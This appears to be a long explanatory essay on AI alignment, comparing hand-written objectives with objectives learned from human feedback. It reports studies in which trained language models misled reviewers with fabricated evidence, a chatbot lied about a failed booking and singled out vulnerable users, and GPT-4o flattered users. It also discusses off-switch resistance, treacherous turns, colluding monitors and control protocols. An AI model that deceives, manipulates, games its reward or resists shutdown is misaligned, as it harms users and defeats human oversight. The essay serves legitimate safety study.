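In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used about 150 hours of human reviewing to measure how often people accepted wrong answers from language models. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) The models either wrote programs or answered questions about a long passage by choosing between two answers and arguing for their choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The researchers could count the reviewers' mistakes because they knew the right answers.

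| Task and source of the training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, reward model trained on public votes between chatbots | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

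The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. The reviewers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not putting in less effort.

Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or invented irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and the reviewer cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so reviewers relied on their own few tests, which its wrong programs tended to pass.

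These results support the fourth step of the argument, though the effect is smaller than in the invented example. The pass rate of bad designs rose tenfold in that example, but by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 in the experiment, which began from a much worse starting point. Before being rewarded for approval, the models had already learned from human text and practised imitating human arguments or programs. The experiment therefore measures the effect of rewarding approval in a system that already models humans, not in one that lacks such models.

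The exact rates are now out of date. The models had 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and Wen and colleagues did not give reviewers any help from AI. A better model makes fewer mistakes for reviewers to miss, but it can also produce more convincing arguments for the mistakes it does make, so it isn't clear whether the rates would be higher or lower today.

### Reviewers who wrote the objective

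The programming result complicates Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, because Wen and colleagues trained that model on a formal objective. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. They chose this reward because a pilot study showed that their reviewers typically checked a program with two or three simple tests. The model learned to write incorrect programs that people accepted as correct and that passed people's own tests, which the model had never seen.

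It worked because the researchers deliberately made the objective copy the reviewers' habits. The same thing can happen by accident whenever reviewers write the objective themselves. Transit planners who forget wheelchair users when they write the objective will probably forget them again when they review the plans. An optimiser that saves money by leaving out the lifts could therefore pass their review without knowing anything about them.

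To extend the earlier numbers to this case, suppose some of the bad designs have flaws that neither the objective nor the reviewers would detect, and that these designs pass 90% of the time, as often as good ones. The other bad designs still pass 5% of the time.

| Share of bad designs with a flaw in the shared blind spot | Pass rate of all bad designs | Chance that a passing design is good |
|---|---|---|
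| None | 5% | 67% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 43% |
| 25% | 26% | 28% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 17% |

If half the bad designs fall into the blind spot, the review is about as uninformative as it was after training on approval. Stronger optimisation makes bad designs more likely to fall there, because it removes only the flaws that the objective penalises.

Avoiding human models is therefore not enough for an independent audit. The audit also needs people who did not write the objective.

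Outside reviewers are still easier to find for a written objective than for a learned one. A wheelchair user would notice the missing lifts at once. A system that has learned to please thousands of raters has learned what pleases people in general, and a new reviewer may share the raters' weaknesses. In the question-answering experiments, the reward models had learned from other people's judgements, but the reviewers still accepted more wrong answers.

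Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did improve at the task, and their wrong answers misled reviewers far less often. For programs, correctness meant passing a full set of tests, 34 per problem on average. So the damage in programming came from a poor formal objective, and a better one removed much of it.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Most training against human preferences uses a reward model, which adds its own errors to the ones people make. The standard measurements of what happens when a system exploits the reward model's errors come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI. To avoid the cost of human raters, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the true scores. They trained smaller reward models on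 its choices, optimised a language model against those smaller models, and measured how the true score changed.

It rose and then fell. To measure how hard they had optimised, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as a model's answers become less like those it gave at the start. If $d$ is the square root of this divergence, and the system writes many answers and submits the one that the small reward model likes best, the gain in true score is

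$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula after trying up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar formula with a slower decline.

Independent errors that follow a bell curve cannot explain the fall in the true score, because they would only slow its rise. The reward models must have had worse errors, which the optimisation exploited. More data and larger reward models delayed the decline. A language model with 6 billion parameters did not exploit the reward model noticeably more than one with 1.2 billion, which is mildly reassuring, although today's systems are much larger.

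The problem persists without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports much the same curve, with quality judged by GPT-4, when developers train a language model directly on pairs of answers. Correcting for the tendency to write longer answers did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

The 2022 work could not say exactly how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, give an answer. Suppose the true quality of answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. If developers have $M$ comparisons and allow a KL divergence of at most $K$, then the average improvement is at most

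$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part about data has a simple explanation. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant. The system has learned nothing about any other answer, so it can do no better than pick the best of those, and the best of many draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

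When $pM$ is 1,000, the ceiling is 3.9 standard deviations. A thousand times more data raises it to 5.4. Developers can also use the formula to decide roughly when to stop, since a divergence much above $\log(pM)$ cannot raise the ceiling and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

The proof assumes that the quality of one answer is independent of the quality of another, which is plainly false of real answers. But Aouad and colleagues also trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons, and the same square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in their results. This is the main advance on the 2022 work, along with the use of a much larger model, with 70 billion parameters, to stand in for human judgement.

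Experiments that measure how far a learned copy of a judge departs from the judge itself treat the judge as infallible, so they can't detect the judge's mistakes. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the judges were people, and they were often wrong.

### Training on users' reactions

Paid raters usually judge answers to other people's questions. Companies can also train on free feedback from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the possible effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used language models to play the users, and trained a small chatbot with ordinary safety training on their reactions over several rounds.

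In one setting, the chatbot had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see the tool's output, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had gone through. In another, users described a harmful habit and reacted well when the chatbot encouraged it, so the chatbot learned to do so. This took only a few rounds, even though the behaviour went against its safety training.

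In a later experiment, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage only them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This got good ratings from both groups, whereas encouraging everyone would have got bad ratings from the other 98%, and encouraging no one would have missed the good ratings available from the 2%.

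This is close to what Kumar and Garrabrant had feared. The chatbot had to read about a person's character and predict how that person would react, which a system without human models could not have done. The robot hand that appeared to grasp an object did not need any model of human psychology.

The usual safeguards were disappointing:

- Mixing in safety training, even as 75% of the data, did little to reduce the harm, but it did improve the chatbot's scores on safety tests.
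- Having another language model throw out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking and started talking users out of the trip.
- Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, they showed none at all.

Williams and colleagues simulated the feedback instead of collecting it from real people, and they acknowledge that it is unrealistic in places. In the main experiments, the descriptions of vulnerable users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, although the effect persisted without that hint. Raters are harder to exploit when the system has no description of them, because it can then use only tricks that work on people in general.

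A milder version of the problem reached real users about six months later. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this eagerness to please sycophancy. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later.

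Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data weakened the main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder adds that ChatGPT's new memory feature made the effect stronger. Because several things changed at once and the account is OpenAI's own, nobody outside the company can say how much the new reward contributed.

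The review process failed much as the audit argument predicts. According to The Decoder, OpenAI found no problems in its usual evaluations and small user trials, and it released the update because the results were good. The people in those trials presumably liked being agreed with, as did the users who had pressed thumbs-up. Some expert testers, the closest thing to an independent audit, had doubts about the model's manner, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and their doubts did not stop the release.

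OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 500 million at the time. If 2% of them were vulnerable in the way Williams and colleagues imagined, that would be 10 million people, though nobody knows the real share.

GPT-4o is now an older model, and OpenAI said after the episode that behaviour problems would block future releases. That improves the review procedure but doesn't remove the cause of the problem, which is that user feedback is free and companies want satisfied users.

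### Bugs, threats and simulated minds

Kumar and Garrabrant's other arguments are mostly about mistakes in construction. They expect the first very powerful AI to differ somewhat from its design, because programmers make errors and may be confused about what they are building, so they want every system that closely resembles the intended one to be safe too. For example, they worry that a small error could turn a model of people into a means of manipulating them.

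An AI that knows what people value and works to protect it is also vulnerable to extortion, because a hostile outsider can extract concessions from the AI by threatening those things. An extortionist has much less leverage over an AI that only proves theorems.

Two further arguments depend on the human model being very detailed. The first is that simulated people might suffer, as Arbital also warns. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime". The second is that a faithful model of people who plan and pursue goals might contain a part that does the same, possibly with goals the model's builders did not want. Kumar and Garrabrant consider the added risk from such unexpected agents small. Both arguments are weaker than the audit argument because nobody knows how detailed a model would have to be for either problem to arise.

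Their claim about bugs is easier to examine. They imagine a programmer getting the sign of the objective wrong, so that the system seeks what it should avoid. If the objective is about solving puzzles, the system would be bad at puzzles, but the result could be much worse if the objective describes what people care about.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a bug in OpenAI's early work on GPT-2. The researchers wanted the model to continue stories in a positive and happy way, and had told the people rating its output to give sexually explicit text very low ratings. Then a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, so the text stayed fluent. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the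 opening.

The raters followed their instructions, but every low mark they gave pushed the model further in the wrong direction. The researchers were asleep and did not notice until training had finished. They later suggested giving raters a way to stop a run, like the cord that workers can pull to halt a Toyota production line.

This supports Kumar and Garrabrant up to a point. The raters' judgements clearly described what to avoid, and the bug turned that into a target. However, technical objectives can fail as badly. In 2022, researchers reported that a drug-discovery model proposed highly toxic compounds after they reversed the part of its objective that penalised toxicity. Such a model needs no understanding of minds, but anyone who wants safe drugs from it has to include toxicity to the human body in its objective.

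The danger of reversing an objective's sign depends on whether the objective identifies what harms people and on what the system can do. A chess program with a reversed objective would only lose games. A written safety specification has the same weakness as human ratings, and the more completely it describes harm, the worse its reversal would be. The error is easy to catch, because scoring one good example and one terrible example before training should reveal it, whether the objective is written or learned.

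### The assumptions inside preference learning

A programmer who wants a system to learn from people's choices must still specify exactly how those choices reflect what people want. The Bradley–Terry model, the usual formula behind reward models, is one such assumption, and it does not account for raters who are in a hurry.

The GPT-2 researchers had this problem when they trained models to summarise text. Raters preferred the model's summaries to ones written by people 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The model mostly copied its sources, and 98% of the sentences in its news summaries came straight from the article. Raters had instructions to value accuracy, and copied sentences are usually accurate, but the researchers did not think that this explained such a strong preference. They suspected that raters were checking mainly for copying, because that is quick.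 A reward model cannot distinguish between a rater who wants copied sentences and one who just finds them easy to approve.

The choices were also inconsistent. When two raters picked the best of four summaries of a Reddit post, they agreed 46% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random picks. Two of the researchers agreed 61% of the time.

Inverse reinforcement learning goes further and tries to infer what people want from everything they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone cannot settle the question. They describe a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour $\pi$ and includes all the person's biases:

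$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Now define an opposite planner, $-p$, which does with any reward whatever $p$ would do with the reverse of that reward. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

so a person who wants the exact opposite, and is exactly as bad at getting it as the first person is good, behaves in the same way. Take someone who buys a lottery ticket every week. They may want to be rich and misjudge the odds, or they may simply enjoy the ticket. They may even want to be poor and be going about it badly, if they think tickets are a good investment. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

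Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, does not resolve this ambiguity. Describing the opposite person takes only a couple of extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as describing the real one. Some useless explanations are even simpler, such as that the person wants nothing and acts from habit, or that they want exactly whatever they do. A realistic explanation is longer because it has to describe both the person's goals and their mistakes.

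A system that learns goals from people needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong that no observation could establish. People make them about each other all the time, and often agree on who is being irrational, but a programmer has to build them into a machine. For example, when developers record the answer a rater picked as the better one, they assume that raters choose what they prefer. This rules out the possibility that raters pick the answer they like less, and it is usually a safe assumption.

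Some assumptions about how people's wants relate to their behaviour are less safe than others, because small errors in them can have large effects. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens if the assumed link is slightly wrong. It measures the error in the inferred reward on a scale from 0, where the reward correctly ranks all ways of behaving, to 1, where it ranks them in reverse.

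One of the assumptions concerns the discount rate, which is how quickly a benefit loses value to people as the wait for it grows. If the assumed rate differs at all from the true one, the error in the worst case is at least 0.5. An invented example gives some idea of why. Suppose a person is indifferent between a benefit now and another benefit 100 steps later. If benefits lose 1% of their value at each step, the later one must be worth 2.7 times as much as the earlier one. If they lose 2%, it must be worth 7.5 times as much. The gap widens as the delay grows, so even a tiny error in the rate can matter when the delay is long enough.

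The same result holds if the system is slightly wrong about how actions lead to outcomes. Small errors in the record of what people did can be even worse. Someone who slightly prefers one option acts almost the same as someone who slightly prefers the other, so a few misrecorded actions can reverse the preference the system infers.

In two of the standard models, a wrong assumption about how randomly people act does not change the inferred ranking.

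These are worst cases, and Skalse and Abate do not estimate how common they are. A developer may avoid some of them by ruling out strange reward functions in advance, provided the true one is not ruled out too. The theorems concern behaviour over time, so they don't apply directly to a rater choosing between two chatbot answers. They matter most for the original hope behind inverse reinforcement learning, that a system could watch people and work out what they want, and less if the aim is only to imitate people. An earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), says it is well known that the standard models of behaviour are wrong in most applications. Skalse and Abate add that no future model will be free of error, and advise people to examine a learned reward function carefully, as they would have to do with a written one.

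## Which risk is worse: the positions and their arguments

People have to check a goal whether a programmer wrote it or a network learned it, so a lot depends on which mistakes they can find, and when. Here the "written route" means building a system that has a formal objective and no human model. The "learned route" means building one that learns its goal from people, who also oversee its work. Six questions bear on which is riskier:

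- Can people read the error before they run the system?
- Does the error fall where overseers cannot see it?
- How bad is the worst outcome?
- How does the risk grow as systems become more capable?
- What oversight do developers give up?
- What useful work can the system still do?

Garrabrant and Shah discussed most of these points before an audience in February 2021. Neither expected writing down a formal objective to succeed, but Garrabrant wanted more people to work on it and Shah did not.

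### Reading the error in advance

Dalrymple and colleagues give three reasons not to rely on learned rewards for a safety specification. Most kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts, fit many different reward functions. The learned reward also depends heavily on what the developers assume about how people produced the data. Finally, people usually can't interpret the learned reward model. Armstrong and Mindermann, and Skalse and Abate, supply evidence for the first two reasons, but the third matters most here. Anyone who reads a rule that every trip must take at most 60 minutes can notice that it doesn't mention wheelchairs, but a reward model that ignores wheelchairs has no text in which a reader could notice the omission.

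AI can make written goals easier to check. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using it to criticise a specification or to search for cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For example, it could look for a bus network that satisfies one draft of a city's rules but breaks another, and the planners would then decide which draft was right. Developers could compare two reward models in the same way, but they would not see why the models disagreed.

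People can read a formal objective and still miss its errors. Experts reviewed every statement in DeepMind's library of formal conjectures, and a later audit still found mismatches. Reading an objective also doesn't show what a trained system has learned to pursue. A robot that trained in buildings where the exit was always on the right may have learned to turn right, even if its written objective correctly rewarded reaching the exit. Dalrymple and colleagues list this as a separate danger, and it applies to both routes. They propose verifying the system or its output against the specification, regardless of how developers produced the system.

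### Telling honest modelling from manipulation

In 2019, Kumar and Garrabrant worried that a small design error could turn a system that models people into one that manipulates them. By 2021, Garrabrant thought the best reason to avoid human models was that inspectors may be unable to tell whether a system is modeling people or manipulating them.

Suppose an AI writes a report for its overseer. It might predict which paragraph will confuse the overseer and rewrite it, which is honest, or do the same to a paragraph that would make the overseer suspicious, which is manipulative. In either case, someone inspecting the network would find a prediction of the reader's reaction, followed by a change to the text. If the developers allow no thoughts about people, inspectors only have to tell thoughts about people from thoughts about other subjects, such as physics. Garrabrant guessed that 20 years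 of serious work might make this possible, but he saw no hope of reliably telling honest modelling of people from manipulation. Shah was much more optimistic about oversight, but he agreed that systems are harder to oversee when their intended work resembles manipulation.

Garrabrant suggested that the simpler inspection might use something like mutual information, which measures how much one thing reveals about another. If $S$ is the state of the system and $H$ is a set of facts about people, it is

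$$I(S;H) = \sum_{s,h} p(s,h)\,\log\frac{p(s,h)}{p(s)\,p(h)}$$

This is zero if knowing about people would not help predict the system's state. He compared the idea to checking whether the last layer of a credit-scoring network reveals applicants' race.

An audience member pointed out that this measure would flag too much. Human bodies obey the laws of chemistry, for example, so a system that knows chemistry has some information about people. He proposed counting only the information that remains after accounting for physics and other background facts. Garrabrant replied that he had not meant mutual information as the final test, that it is impractical to calculate, and that the concept they needed might not exist yet.

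His argument about relative difficulty is convincing, but no one has defined what to look for in even the easier inspection. In 2025 *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* said that research on how networks work internally could not yet detect a misaligned system that was trying to pass its tests. Any model that began by learning from human text would fail Garrabrant's inspection immediately, so the inspection could only help developers who trained a system without such text.

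### Reasoning that nobody has judged

Garrabrant and Shah mostly compared the written route with iterated amplification, a method that Paul Christiano proposed. In the version that Hubinger describes, a person answers questions with help from a model, and the model then learns to imitate the person and model working together. The developers repeat this with the improved model:

$$M_{n+1} \approx \text{Amp}(M_n)$$

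Here $\text{Amp}(M_n)$ is a person assisted by the model $M_n$. The person can split a hard question into easier ones and look at how the model handles each. This allows process feedback, meaning judgement of how a system reached its answer.

Both men thought that people who favour amplification or debate between AI systems would lose interest in those methods without process feedback. Shah said that debate without it would just be a two-player contest like AlphaZero's. Process feedback also gives the system much more information about the people judging it, so a strict version of the written route cannot use human process feedback.

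A system on that route must find its own way of reasoning. Garrabrant compared this to running a large evolution, which could produce something that solves scientific problems in an alien way that people find hard to understand. When Shah described this as a lack of process feedback, Garrabrant made his most important concession. He said that, put like that, it was perhaps obviously the larger of the two risks, though he wasn't sure.

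Garrabrant's partial answer was that developers know something about how good decisions ought to be made, and can use it to design the system without training it on people. Shah agreed that this would help, but thought it much easier for a system to learn general reasoning from humans. Garrabrant also expected powerful systems to develop internal parts that search for ways to achieve goals, which could be goals that nobody chose. These parts would be somewhere in "giant spaghetti code" that nobody understands.

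Losing human feedback on the process matters less in mathematics, where a proof checker examines every step of a proof. However, the checker examines only the steps the system writes down, not the computation that produced them. In engineering, people would often have only the finished design and whatever tests they could run on it.

### Google DeepMind's approach to oversight

Four years after the conversation, Shah was the first author of *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to use AI to help people oversee AI. The aim is to judge each output as well as a human overseer would if they fully understood why the system produced it and had unlimited time to reflect on it. Developers could get closer to this by training two copies of a model to point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge.

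Some invented numbers show what this could achieve. Suppose the judge alone notices 40% of subtle flaws and the second copy points out 80% of them. If the two miss flaws independently, the share that gets through is

$$0.6 \times 0.2 = 12\%$$

If the second copy points out none of the flaws the judge would have missed, the share goes back up to 60%. This could happen if the copies miss the same flaws as the judge or if they collude. According to the paper, any safety argument that relies on AI monitors must account for possible collusion.

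The paper also acknowledges that human judges may be biased even on fairly simple questions, and suggests modelling the biases and correcting for them if they turn out to matter. That might make the judgements more accurate, but it requires a detailed model of where human judgement fails, which a manipulative system would also need.

A second line of defence is meant to limit harm in case training has failed. Developers would restrict the AI's access and record what it does, as they would with an employee they don't trust. A cheap monitor would check its outputs and pass suspicious ones to a more expensive monitor. According to the paper, developers should not train the AI on the monitor's verdicts, because it could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

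The plan is a research agenda, and its authors say many of its problems are still open. They assume capabilities will not jump suddenly without a comparable increase in computing power or research effort. They don't claim the approach would work for arbitrarily capable systems, and they list formal methods among the longer-term ideas that deserve investment.

### Russell's argument about the off switch

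The worst outcome of either route is a powerful system that people can't correct. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that a machine with a fixed objective has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't achieve its objective once it is off. It would have this reason even without a survival instinct.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, turned this into a mathematical model. A robot has a plan whose value to a person is $U$. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or propose the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The advantage of waiting over the best alternative is

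$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

where $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows a plan worth $U$. Suppose the robot is choosing between acting and waiting under different beliefs:

| What the robot believes about the plan | What it believes about the person | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is certainly worth 10 | Never makes a mistake | 10 | 10 |
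| It is certainly worth 10 | Makes the wrong choice 5% of the time | 10 | 9.5 |
| 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −50 | Makes the wrong choice 5% of the time | 4 | 8.3 |
| 90% chance of 10, 10% chance of −50 | Switches it off 30% of the time, at random | 4 | 2.8 |

In the second row the robot is sure of its objective, so it treats the person only as a source of mistakes and does better by disabling the switch. In the third row it is unsure, and the person will usually stop a bad plan. With these numbers, waiting is still better unless the person is wrong more than about 36% of the time.

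Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also discuss a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not let the toddler switch it off, because its task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if people make imperfect decisions, a robot will leave its switch working only if it is uncertain about what they want, although this uncertainty may not be enough.

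In the last row of the table, the robot is as uncertain as in the third row, but it has no reason to wait because it treats being switched off as a random event, like a lightning strike. This is a problem for the written route because a system can benefit from Russell's solution only if it takes a person's decision as evidence of what that person wants, which requires a human model. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention earlier work by Nate Soares and colleagues that tried to add tolerance of shutdown to an existing objective. At best, this made the robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

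The argument applies to systems that can affect their own off switch, which a program that can only submit proofs cannot do. For systems that act more freely, Dalrymple's plan weakens the motive to interfere with the switch by setting a pass mark and a fixed shutdown time, but these are written requirements and may contain errors.

Ordinary preference learning has the same problem. If developers train a chatbot against a reward model that gives each answer a single score, the score is as fixed as any formula. Even a system that starts out uncertain about what people want has less reason to accept correction as it becomes more certain. This is harmless if it has learned correctly, but as Skalse and Abate showed, a small error in its assumptions could make it confident about the wrong thing.

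### Treating the written goal as evidence

One compromise is to write an objective but have the system treat it as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a method for this. The system assumes that the objective would work well in the situations the designer had in mind, but doesn't assume that it will work in others.

In simplified notation, if $w$ is what the author really wants, the probability that the author writes the objective $\tilde w$ is

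$$P(\tilde w \mid w) \propto \exp\big(\beta \times \text{true value of what } \tilde w \text{ produces in the training situation}\big)$$

The number $\beta$ measures the author's skill. An author with $\beta = 0$ picks an objective at random, and one with a high $\beta$ nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible $w$.

The invented city from the transit example shows how this helps. The Direct design won there when the planners counted a missing trip as 90 minutes. It would have won with any figure above 68 minutes, so the same design would have won at 70 or 900.

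Suppose only 5% of trips in a second city are outer trips, instead of 20%. With the same three designs, a program that takes the figure of 90 literally chooses Downtown. Direct is the best design here only if a missing trip counts as more than 128 minutes. A program that used inverse reward design would allow for the right figure being above or below 128, because the planners' choice in the first city doesn't show which it is. If it then chose the design with the least bad worst case, it would pick Direct.

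Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design on small grid maps. The designer rewarded a robot for reaching a target and for preferring dirt to grass, but forgot about lava, which did not appear on the training maps. On the test maps, 5% of the cells were lava. A robot that took the reward literally often drove through lava, whereas a robot that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case usually avoided it. It did so even when it had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements for each cell. Both robots did worse when a program first classified every cell as dirt, grass or target. The program sometimes labelled lava as a target, which misled the literal robot. The classification also made it harder for the other robot to work out which rewards the designer might have meant.

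Planning for the worst case is important to the method because a robot that only averages over the possible rewards behaves as if it were certain of the average. But a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid valuable things, such as a pot of gold. The researchers thought the solution would be to ask the designer follow-up questions. Each answer would add to what the system knows about the designer, so a long series of questions would amount to preference learning.

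The method in *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) needs a much smaller model of people than a chatbot has, and that model would be of little use for manipulating anyone. The system needs information about the training situation, the objectives the designer could have written, and how an agent would behave under each. The method also assumes that the designer chose reasonably well among those objectives.

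However, the method protects only against problems that the designer's tests could not have revealed. If the training maps had included lava and the designer had carelessly let the robot drive through it, the system would have treated this as evidence that lava was acceptable. Similarly, planners who ignored wheelchair users in the first city would appear not to care about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model of the designer doesn't cover systematic mistakes like these. The method also requires the true goal to be among the possibilities the system considers.

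### Systems far above human level

Shah accepted that a STEM-only AI could be the safer choice if it were somewhat more capable than people. It could not easily carry out a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it can act successfully against people, because success requires knowing how people will react. He was much more worried about a STEM-only AI far above human level. If it had goals, it might want more resources, which would give it a reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could then learn very quickly and act before anyone noticed. He thought there was at least a hope that a system trained under human oversight would really be trying to help.

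Hubinger reached a similar view a year earlier. He expected that, in the limit, the best systems for solving STEM problems would have aims that put them at odds with people, because acquiring resources, for example, is useful for almost any goal. The written route would then depend on inspection tools to stop such aims from developing in practice. He thought preventing them could be much easier in systems without human models, partly because a system that models people may become more like an agent itself.

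He also found a loophole. A system that thinks only about its assigned problems could create a second system that thinks about other things. To prevent this, developers could try to rule out any part of the system that searches for ways to achieve goals, or they could allow only "myopic" parts, which follow a fixed standard without considering the consequences of their output. It is unclear whether either can be done.

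Someone in the audience raised a related danger, that an AI that understands agents in general could try to attack whoever is running it, even without knowing they are human. Shah agreed that developers who ban thoughts about people should probably ban thoughts about agents too. Garrabrant found such thoughts less frightening than thoughts about people, but he wasn't sure that a system could do very powerful science without them.

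Dalrymple and colleagues describe a more restricted system that only proves theorems and adds them to a library. It would take no actions that meaningfully affect the world, which limits its opportunities to seek power. They would train it on the literature of mathematics and computer science. This literature contains less information about people than the whole web does, but it still contains some, because computer scientists also write about passwords, user interfaces and AI safety.

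Garrabrant replied to Shah that he didn't want to use the written route forever. He thought people would eventually have to get their values into the systems that shape the future, and he saw STEM-only AI as a way to postpone this. Shah didn't object to postponing it and was unsure how much weight to give his own worry about extreme capability.

Manipulation may also show up earlier on the learned route. A system that knows people well can flatter or mislead them while it is still weak, as GPT-4o did in 2025, and its developers can then study the problem. A system with no human model would show no sign of manipulation until it began to learn about people, and by then it might already be far more capable than they are. This is a reason to stop well short of that level of capability on the written route. Systems that capable are also a problem on the learned route, because overseers find it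 harder to judge a system the further it surpasses them.

### What a system without human models could do

Hubinger thought a STEM-only AI could be extremely valuable. It might cure major diseases or develop nanotechnology, and the resulting profits or strategic advantage could support work on making other kinds of AI safe. But it could not do that work itself, because its safety depends on never modeling people, and aligning AI requires modeling what people want. He said none of the other ten proposals he reviewed had this limitation.

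He also warned that its discoveries could make advanced AI easier to build without making it safer. Developers might reduce this danger by concentrating on technology that could help with alignment, such as emulating a human brain on a computer. He was unsure how far they could do this.

Garrabrant had a similar use in mind. In an example he called silly, researchers use STEM-only AI to invent brain scanning and turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, which then runs a huge network of simulated people who consult one another. Iterated amplification only approximates this ideal, and he thought the ideal would be much safer than the approximation. The example at least shows how knowledge of physics might help with alignment even if the AI never studied people.

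Steven Byrnes, who was in the audience, doubted that an AI that can't interact with people could compete with one that can, or do much to solve alignment. Shah also thought such systems would probably be uncompetitive. Garrabrant had suggested that AI development would have gone in roughly the direction he favoured if nobody had worried about safety. When Shah replied that developers would have used human feedback anyway, because it is so much easier than writing a reward function, Garrabrant agreed. The history of chatbots since then supports Shah's claim about human feedback.

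### How to divide the effort

Garrabrant put a moderate probability on systems without human models being significantly easier to align, but only a small one on their being enough to "save the world". Shah was slightly more pessimistic about both. They disagreed mainly about the alternative, amplification. Shah thought it was over a hundred times more likely to succeed than the written route when he considered whether a whole plan would work, and not only how risky it was.

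By the end, Garrabrant no longer claimed to know which route was riskier. He argued that the two risks are different in kind and that researchers should investigate both, since only one route has to work. If the routes succeed independently with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

Suppose the learned route has a 50% chance of working and the written route has a 0.5% chance. Trying both raises the total only to 50.25%. If the chances are 5% and 2%, trying both gives 6.9%, more than a third better than the learned route alone. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone pessimistic about oversight would put more effort into the written route. The calculation ignores the progress lost by dividing researchers between the two routes, and the possibility that both fail for the same reason, such as a lack of good inspection tools.

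Shah became slightly more interested in written objectives, mainly because process feedback might add risks that developers could avoid. He still would not have put resources into them.

Shah has the better case for general-purpose systems, because nobody has a workable way to give them complete written goals. Garrabrant has the better case for confined tools, which can do useful work without knowing much about people. The table lists the conditions that favour each route and the assumptions behind them.

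| Condition | Route with the lesser risk | Premise it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| The system only returns results that a program can check completely, such as proofs | Written | The task is stated correctly, and the system cannot reach the checker or anything else |
| The system acts freely in the world, or its task is mainly about people | Learned | People's judgements supply important concerns that nobody would manage to write down |
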